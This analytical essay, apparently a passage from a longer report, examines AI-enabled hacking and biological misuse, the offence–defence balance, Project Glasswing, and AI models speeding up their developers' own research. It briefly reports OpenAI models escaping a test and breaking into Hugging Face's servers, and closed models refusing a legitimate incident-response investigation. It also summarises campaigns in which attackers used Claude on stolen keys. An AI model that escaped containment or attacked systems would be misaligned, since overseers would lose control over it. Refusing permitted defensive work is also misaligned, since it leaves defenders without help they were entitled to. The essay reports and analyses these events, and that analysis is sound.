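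Even providers can't see everything that happens on their own services. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a service that kept no record of what customers wrote. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. The most careful malicious users are presumably the hardest to catch, so the known cases would be clumsier than average.

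Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, which let Anthropic see some of what people ask of other companies' models. In one request, a user whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military supplied footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person was behaving abnormally. The user thought they were talking to Kimi, Moonshot's model.

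Security companies investigate break-ins from the victims' side, so they see different evidence. CrowdStrike could identify DeepSeek because it recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions to Artex. It reported seeing about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. The rise is steep, but investigators also find more uses of a tool once they have learned to recognise it.

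Everyone who publishes such findings has something to gain. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, points out that when the September report came out, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over what he saw as irresponsible AI development. A report full of disrupted plots makes a company look vigilant, and this one also argued for vetted-access programmes of the kind Anthropic runs. But the report is also candid about requests that got through, and admitting that its product helped to steal national identity records is embarrassing for Anthropic. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, and after the Artex campaign it recommended software such as its own. These interests are a reason to be careful with broad claims about trends, but a weaker reason to doubt specific details that victims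 or other investigators could contradict.

News coverage has also introduced errors. Anthropic's report said that laboratory evaluations of models give evidence of capability but cannot show that anyone would use it to develop weapons, and it offered its biological cases as a way to fill that gap. CBS News reported that the cases themselves had this limitation.

### Criminals, lone actors and states

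Anthropic argues that AI has given individuals and gangs the capabilities of states, and that all three now differ more in intent than in sophistication. The cases support part of this. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude for a month, on stolen keys, to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist got inside at least 14 organisations and built a search engine to look up people associated with a political movement. Its data included stolen health identifiers.

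| Operation | Organisations targeted | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, suspected Chinese state group, 2025 | About 30 | Up to 4 |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students, 2026 | About 50 | At least 3 |
| French-speaking activist working alone, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 |
| Vapor Panda, suspected Chinese state group, 2026 | More than 200 | About 140 claimed, 9 with confirmed later activity |

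On these numbers, the lone activist succeeded a third of the time and GTG-1002 at most about an eighth. The two rates aren't fairly comparable, because a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a bank and the sources define success differently. Still, the figures show that one person with a rented or stolen model can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations.

The activist may have needed some skill. They wrote custom scanning software and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and it is hard to tell how much of that Claude could have done for a beginner. The ransomware seller in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) is a better example of a low-skilled user, but Anthropic observed only that the ransomware was for sale, not that anyone had used it in a successful attack.

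So far, AI has mainly helped criminals do more of what they already did. They can search more places for stolen passwords, sort what they steal faster and extort more companies per month. Some now also steal AI access, to resell it and to run attacks at the victim's expense. One Russian-speaking gang attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The gang failed, but its attempt suggests that criminals expect better models to be worth stealing.

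States already have trained staff, so AI may add less to each of their operations than to a lone hacker's. But they can use the results in ways that few others can. Anthropic describes a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to recruit people in Syria, in the local dialect, to inform on Uyghur fighters there. The operator looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because a state that can send police to those relatives can use them as leverage.

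In biology, lone actors largely lose their advantage. Students with the best models of mid-2025 mostly failed to complete the core sequence of steps, even in a laboratory already built and stocked for them. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had institutions, colleagues and, in some cases, access to live viruses. A model that improves planning and analysis helps these scientists immediately because they can carry out the plan.

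## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Most of the hackers in those cases used models that their targets could have used too. A model that finds a weakness for an intruder will also find it for the owner, who can then repair it. Whether the spread of such models does more harm than good therefore depends on the offence–defence balance. One measure of this balance is how much an attacker must spend to cancel out an extra dollar of defence. If ten cents is enough, the balance favours attack.

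*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a policy report on AI and hacking, argues that the balance between attackers and defenders varies from tool to tool, and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it.

### Why attackers may gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model ground invasions and hacking, and find that increases in investment by both sides favour attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Defenders gain at high levels because they can eventually man the whole border or find every software flaw, which leaves attackers no opening.

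A toy calculation shows how this could work in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each have the same chance q of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so it can expect to have

100 × q × (1 − q)

usable flaws. If both sides have poor tools and q is 1%, that is about one flaw. At 10% it is 9, and at 50% it is 25. Then the number falls, to 9 at 90% and about one at 99%. Better tools for everyone make the program much more dangerous before they make it safe.

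The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. In practice, similar models often find the same flaws. This helps defenders, because fixing the flaws their own model found also removes many that an attacker's model would find. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of flaws. Programmers keep adding new ones, and better models find old ones that earlier models missed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had built working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, according to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. The Chrome work alone produced 62 entries in the public catalogue of flaws, all serious. Developers had fixed the flaws before the announcement,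 and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the tests. But if the claim is right, six months of searching with Mythos had not come close to finding all the flaws in some of the world's most carefully examined software.

The least realistic assumption is that a defender who finds a flaw has fixed it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how easily the flaw can be fixed. It also depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway and whether each side can use it. Disclosure tends to work well in software because one company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines. The human body can't be patched this way, so publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous may give defenders nothing they can use quickly.

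### The head-start problem

Suppose defenders get a powerful model first and rivals get an equally good one L months later. If repairs take D months, defenders remain exposed for

D − L months,

or not at all if D is smaller than L. For L, AISI's estimate of how far open models trail in hacking gives 4 to 7 months.

D includes writing the patch and installing it. Writing it is fairly quick. In May 2026 Anthropic put the average time to write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. Installing it takes longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed companies that run IT systems for other organisations, and 45% of them took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

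Before either step, somebody has to check the flaw and report it, and this is where the longest delays occur. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) knew of 629 patches for all the open-source flaws that its models had found in the past year. So even if every one of those patches went to a flaw on the May list, developers had fixed less than 3% of the list after more than five months. (Some of the suspected flaws weren't real, many were minor, and Anthropic probably missed some patches. But it rated 6,202 of them as serious, and 629 patches would cover only a tenth of those.)

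| Repair | D in months | Exposure if L is 4 months | Exposure if L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to write a patch, installed at once | 0.5 | None | None |
| The same, but three months to install | 3.5 | None | None |
| The same, after five months waiting for someone to check and report the flaw | 8.5 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

A lag of 4 to 7 months should give a well-staffed company time to fix the flaws it finds in its own code, but it probably won't be long enough for a volunteer project at the back of the queue or for that project's users.

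The head start is also shorter for defenders who get access late. The EU obtained OpenAI's security tool only in July 2026, after months of negotiation, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. The head start began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, so a defender who started in July would have had only one to four months of it left.

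Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch's Firefox test. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. The model also built 8 attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Such attacks make the three months that many companies take to install a patch riskier than the formula implies.

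Developers usually get 90 days to patch a security flaw before the finder publishes the details. Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline would reduce D for projects that can meet it. For the others, attackers could learn about a flaw before it is patched.

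### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Axios, which put the total at around 40, reported that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations, many in industries such as power, water and health care, to the original 50 or so.

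After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher.

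All the totals come from Anthropic. The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of 33 organisations, which had released over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can fix several. The estimate that the real number is five times higher is an extrapolation, and organisations that answered a survey about their successes may have had more successes than those that didn't answer.

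Anthropic's open-source results have been checked more. Security firms that Anthropic engaged reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws by November and judged 94.2% of them genuine. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including many that no firm had reviewed, and it knew of patches for 12% of them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Companies fixing their own code with Claude Security, a tool that uses a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For many defenders, access to the strongest model therefore seems less important than having someone with the time and authority to change the code.

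The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That seems inconsistent with AISI's tests, where Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks. Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy also made its claims impossible to check.

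By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. It also counted only 217 fixes, the same number reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That figure covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's count of 629 includes patches for flaws whose details are still secret. Both numbers are small compared with the 37,966 suspected flaws on the dashboard.

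VulnCheck treats the two exploited flaws as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number is equally consistent with the programme working, because attackers shouldn't get much use out of a flaw that defenders find first and keep secret until they have fixed it.

The maintainers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, saying they weren't vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. No security firm had checked these reports before the scanner sent them, so the 94.2% figure doesn't apply to them and the maintainers had to do the checking.

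OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders access to its security models. OpenAI says that NATO has used it heavily and that Ukraine is using it to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's national response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik issued fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Stopping real attacks is better evidence of a benefit to defenders than a count of flaws found.

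In November 2026 ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU's institutions, reported on a review that used models from OpenAI and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. This differs sharply from curl's experience, and human experts may explain some of the difference. The result comes from public agencies, though OpenAI's summary of it is promotional. The 95% figure doesn't show how many suspected flaws the maintainers hadn't assessed, or how many of the genuine ones were serious. ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. The worst could have let an attacker take over accounts in a program for tracking security flaws.

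### Black October

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, five major security problems became public, and people in the industry started calling the month "Black October". The most alarming was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that could let a remote attacker take control of a server. Around 70% of websites use PHP.

Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that defenders found the flaws in PHP using AI. A firm called Calif used OpenAI models, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house ones. People had suspected since 2004 that an attack using such flaws might be possible, but nobody had managed to build one. The two teams told the PHP Foundation privately, but the details leaked before a patch was ready. Volunteers did much of the emergency work, and Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

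With PHP2Shell, defenders had no head start. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Attackers later took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack.

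The other problems turned out differently:

- *Plex*, a program for streaming films from a home computer, had released a fix in early August. Attackers began installing software to mine cryptocurrency on unpatched machines a day after a researcher described the flaws in October.
- *GitLab*, where programmers store code, fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity. Nobody has publicly reported an attack using it, though attackers did go after an older GitLab flaw.
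- *Brotli*, a compression tool built into many other programs, had a flaw that attackers tried to exploit. In one documented case, the last stage of the attack failed in all 50 laboratory replays.
- *eMudhra*, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had eight weak keys. Chrome blocked them within two hours of the report, and there is no confirmed case of misuse.

Wiz found that the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in a week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had some vulnerable machines. Many victims probably didn't know they were running PHP, because it was inside a product they had bought. In late October the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

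### Nathan Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before these events, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He was responding to people such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model. Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable and which had been available for over a month without much visible harm.

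On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he thought only the first had happened. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker with a flaw in Firefox, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

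The comparison with GLM-5.3 has a weakness that Lambert doesn't discuss. Z.ai announced that model in August, four months after Mythos, and by then Mozilla and others had already fixed hundreds of flaws. Releasing Mythos in April would have cut L to zero, so what happened after August is only weak evidence about what would happen without a head start. Lambert had earlier called the delay before open models catch up a "total blessing", in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

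The events of October aren't clear evidence against open models either. Defenders found the PHP flaws using closed models. When Hacktron tested how long models took to adapt the PHP attack to a new target, leading closed models did it in hours, while the open models it tried failed.

### Is attack winning, or is repair working?

In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. This could be good news, because most of these flaws already existed and defenders can fix the ones they know about. But attackers with similar models may be finding the same flaws without reporting them, so we can't tell from the number of reports alone whether defenders are better off.

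Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. A steady share is only partly reassuring, because if more flaws are found, more will be exploited. Attackers are also getting faster. Among the flaws they exploited, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, and about 23% were attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

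These figures suggest that repair is working where one organisation controls the code and can push out updates, as with Chrome, and failing where nobody is clearly responsible for installing them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, software is probably still in the phase where better tools help attackers, or just past the point where attackers' advantage is greatest. Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects vendors to eventually use AI to remove flaws from their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*. If vendors check new code before release, q could get close to 100% for that code, but old code would remain in routers and hospital equipment that their owners may never update.

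### The case for broad access

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). This meant giving the model the attacker's commands and malicious code. Leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days.

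The AI researcher Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch, called this a clear example of open models making defence easier. More than 70 companies made a similar case in a letter that month, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, according to CBS News. The EU's action plan tells organisations to start using the AI that is already available, including open-source models, to fix flaws faster, as The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that an organisation can run open tools privately and inspect what they did, which matters when the data includes its own secrets. (Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, so it isn't a neutral witness.)

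The incident shows that safeguards can hurt a defender while it is responding to an attack. It is weaker evidence that the best models should be open. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier and was good enough, so a defender in this position doesn't seem to need open access to the latest model. A closed model without the refusals would also have worked. Since October, Anthropic has offered reduced safeguards for incident response to security teams that pass its checks. That helps teams that apply before an attack, but small organisations may not know to do this, and ENISA's experience suggests that even a government agency can wait months.

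Ondrejka, whose company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from easier access, concedes the main objection. The same ability lets someone reconstruct an attack or build one, and intruders can steal approved users' credentials. Tom Uren, a security analyst, thinks the argument over restriction is already out of date. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he agrees with intelligence agencies that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. This is plausible for the abilities open models already have, but it doesn't follow for a stronger closed model that arrives next year, when a head start of a few more months might again be useful.

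### Why biology and fraud are different

The head-start calculation works for hacking because defenders can use the L months to fix the flaws that attackers would later find. They mostly can't do this in biology. They don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose, so work on a specific vaccine starts when people fall ill. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Exposure therefore lasts for nearly all of D, however long the head start was. Extra months still help with general precautions, such as stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders, but these reduce the damage without removing the weakness.

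*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an online essay generally sympathetic to open source, makes the same distinction. It argues that even if defenders keep infrastructure safe, human bodies remain "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful second phase may therefore never arrive in biology, or may depend on slow physical changes such as cleaner indoor air. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in hacking. Hugging Face needed a model that refuses less in hacking, whereas defenders in biology can't get a patch for the human body by asking a model.

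Fraud can't be patched either, because it exploits people's trust. ENISA has warned that criminals use AI to write convincing messages and to fake voices and video, according to TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog*. Cheap models are probably good enough for much of this, so restricting the best ones would delay fraudsters only briefly. Yet fraudsters usually need a bank to move the money, and the bank can check the payment first. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is a single case, reported by the model's developer. But a bank sees millions of payments, can hold a suspicious one for a day and can learn from the fraud it misses. A pandemic would do too much harm for defenders to rely on learning from their failures in the same way.

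## Why a holder may want to use the model first

Defenders can use the months before others get an equally good model to repair their software, but the first holder can also use that time in other ways. Anthropic used its months alone with Mythos to look for software flaws so that the software's owners could fix them. A spy agency might have read other governments' email instead, and a company that cared only about its lead might have set every available copy of the model to work on a successor. Each would have a reason to start soon, because its advantage would end once others had an equally good model.

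Suppose exclusive use of a model is worth v per month and lasts L months. A holder that waits w months before starting gets

v × (L − w),

or nothing if w is longer than L. With a five-month lead, two months of safety checks cost the holder 40% of the value. With a five-year lead, the same checks cost about 3%.

The formula assumes that the gains stop when the lead ends, as they might for a company that charges high prices until a competitor appears. But some gains outlast the lead. The holder keeps any documents it stole and any better model it built with the first one's help. These uses are probably the most tempting, because even a short lead can produce a permanent gain.

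Wanting to use a model first is different from wanting to build it first. Someone who steals a model's weights has built nothing but still has a reason to use them quickly. A developer can want to build a model first and still plan to use it slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, but he also proposes a legal limit on how soon companies may use new models to improve the next ones.

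Early use differs from a first strike, which is an attack meant to disable an opponent before it can act. A government can use the model early without harming anyone, for example by patching security flaws in its own power grid while it still has a lead. The two overlap when the early use is itself an attack, such as breaking into a rival's laboratory to ruin its training runs.

### Spies can move faster than armies

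Half a year is too short to redesign a missile, test it and train soldiers to use it. But an intelligence service already does much of its work through software, so it could start using a better hacking model within days, and it would keep whatever it copied. Vapor Panda used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, so a hacking team can at least attempt a lot in a short time.

Military planning is somewhere in between. A model can read satellite images or draft plans without new weapons, but officers need time to connect it to classified data and learn when to trust it. The Pentagon's agreements to put AI systems on its classified networks should shorten that delay for later models.

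The ability to break encryption can lose its value slowly for one use and quickly for another. Intelligence agencies in the US and elsewhere collect huge amounts of encrypted data that they can't yet read, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An agency that learned to break the encryption could read this archive even if the senders had since upgraded, and it would still have the archive if a rival discovered the same method. It would therefore have little need to hurry with the archive, except that old secrets lose value. But it could read new messages only until the senders changed their encryption, so it would lose a month of messages for every month it delayed.

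Using an advantage can also destroy it. In the Second World War, the Allies sometimes located ships by reading German codes, then sent a reconnaissance plane over them before attacking, so that the crews would think the plane had found them. A holder that expects its opponent to notice and adapt may do better to use a capability sparingly, even if its lead is short.

### Exploit the flaw or report it

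A state that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it in secret or report it to the developer, who can fix it for everyone. If the state's own hospitals and ministries run the software, keeping the flaw secret leaves them open to attack by any rival that also finds it.

Let r be the chance that a rival does. Suppose that exploiting the flaw is worth 40 points to the state, and that a rival using it against the state's own side would cost 100. Reporting the flaw scores 0, since the state gives up the gain and avoids the loss. Exploiting it is then worth

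40 − 100r,

which is better than reporting it if r is below 40%.

The state might also quietly repair its most important systems and then exploit the flaw elsewhere. Suppose this cuts the possible loss to 30 but lowers the payoff by 5 points, because of the work involved and the risk of tipping somebody off. The expected payoff is then 35 − 30r.

| Chance that a rival finds the flaw too | Exploit it in secret | Repair own key systems quietly, then exploit | Report it |
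|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 33.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 29 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | 17 | 0 |
| 90% | −50 | 8 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, a state that can protect itself quietly never reports a flaw. That result depends on whose losses the state counts. Quiet repairs don't reach small firms, most hospitals or allied countries, and a state that cared about them would put the possible loss much higher than 30. A criminal gang ignores everyone else's losses, so it exploits or sells the flaw whatever the value of r.

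Before AI could search for flaws, r seems to have been low. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, exploiting the flaw in the example is worth about 34 points. But similar AI models often find the same flaws, so r could rise sharply once a rival has a comparable model.

The state could exploit the flaw during its lead and report it before the rival catches up. Suppose the 40 points come in at 8 a month over a five-month lead. If a patch takes two weeks to write and three months to install, the state has to report the flaw after a month and a half so that repairs finish in time, and it earns only 12 points. If repairs take longer than the lead, it should report the flaw immediately. Better models therefore give a careful state a reason to report more flaws. They may also let it find so many that it can report some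 and keep others.

A rival can also steal knowledge of a flaw. In 2017 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, and had told Microsoft only after learning that someone had obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, when many machines still didn't have the fix, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

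### The encryption disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

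The urgency and the reassurance are compatible, because the wording allows for a threat that is narrow or a few years away, and replacing encryption takes years. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. A lead of a few months is far too short for repairs that take at least four years, so it makes sense to hurry even if nobody can carry out an attack yet.

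The announcement is also weaker evidence of a sudden emergency than it may seem, because the NSA's *News & Highlights* shows the agency had already announced measures on 1 October to speed up the same transition. Its guidance in December told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But the NSA didn't say anyone had broken these methods, and it had never approved them for these networks.

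Most of what the companies found is secret. The agencies didn't name the affected systems or give technical details, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Eight large technology companies publicly backed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of one of them, Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. "Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), but he couldn't give all the details yet.

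Anthropic did publish one set of results that week, four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that even quantum computers are thought unable to solve. Two of the new quantum-resistant standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it. Anthropic's unreleased models found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems faster than before. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) explains that the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is far slower than existing methods for real keys. Anthropic said that the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind both standards, while the other three papers raised its confidence in another type.

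It was unclear whether the agencies were referring to these papers. The agencies probably meant something else, at least in part, because the papers describe no practical attack. The NSA also kept recommending that everyone move quickly to the lattice standards, which would be strange if it thought those standards were the weak point.

The companies and the government faced, on a large scale, the choice between exploiting discoveries and reporting them. The NSA said that more than one company had disclosed discoveries. If those discoveries overlapped, r is high, at least among leading laboratories. CBS News also raises the possibility that someone could steal the discoveries from the laboratories. Both possibilities favour telling the people who can fix the problem, which is roughly what the companies did when they went to the government first and kept their methods from the public.

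But telling a government lets it choose whether to tell everyone else. The NSA both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, so it could follow the strategy in the table's third column, fixing its own networks and exploiting the weaknesses abroad. Its public advice makes this less rewarding, since foreign ministries can read it and upgrade too, but slow ones would remain exposed. There is no public evidence that the US has used the discoveries against anyone, though such use would probably stay secret.

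The agencies expect criminals and American adversaries to get similar AI capabilities eventually, and want to strengthen systems before that happens. But upgrading can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that stolen data was now "on an even tighter clock than before".

### Using a model to build its successor

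An AI company can use a new model to improve the next one. Suppose that exclusive use of a model raises the leader's research speed by a fraction u, while its rivals carry on at the normal pace. In L months the leader makes (1 + u)L months' worth of normal progress and the rivals make L months' worth, so the lead grows by

(1 + u)L − L = uL.

If a company starts five months ahead (L = 5), its lead grows by 1.25 months to 6.25 months when u is 0.25, and by 5 months to 10 months when u is 1.

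Estimates of u rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold and attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI. In September the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without getting its next model any sooner.

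On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Its staff had spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

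At a rate of 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that gives a u of 0.72. The lead would then grow by 3.6 months over five months. But the figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. If AI still accounted for 80% of the extra speed, u would be 0.32 and the lead would grow by 1.6 months. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

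Rivals use AI in their research too, which the simple formula ignores. If Anthropic's models raised its speed by 0.72 and an older model raised a rival's by a hypothetical 0.5, Anthropic would gain only 0.22 × 5 = 1.1 months. The lead depends on how much better the exclusive model is than what rivals already have.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that its research had sped up enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy sets the threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR had already argued, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk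 Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold by July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. So Anthropic's overall pace has probably about doubled, but nobody has shown that AI alone has caused a sustained doubling.

Outsiders cannot see some of this early use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that such models accounted for much of the acceleration in its development.

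Anthropic also kept most of METR's best evidence out of the public report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons suggest that Anthropic thinks its research methods could spread. Without the withheld evidence, outsiders can't properly check the estimate of u.

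Yet Anthropic has also given up some early use. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve future models, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt. A 14-day wait sacrifices little progress. If u is 0.72, it loses at most ten days' worth, and a 90-day wait loses at most 65. The real loss is smaller because researchers still have the previous model.

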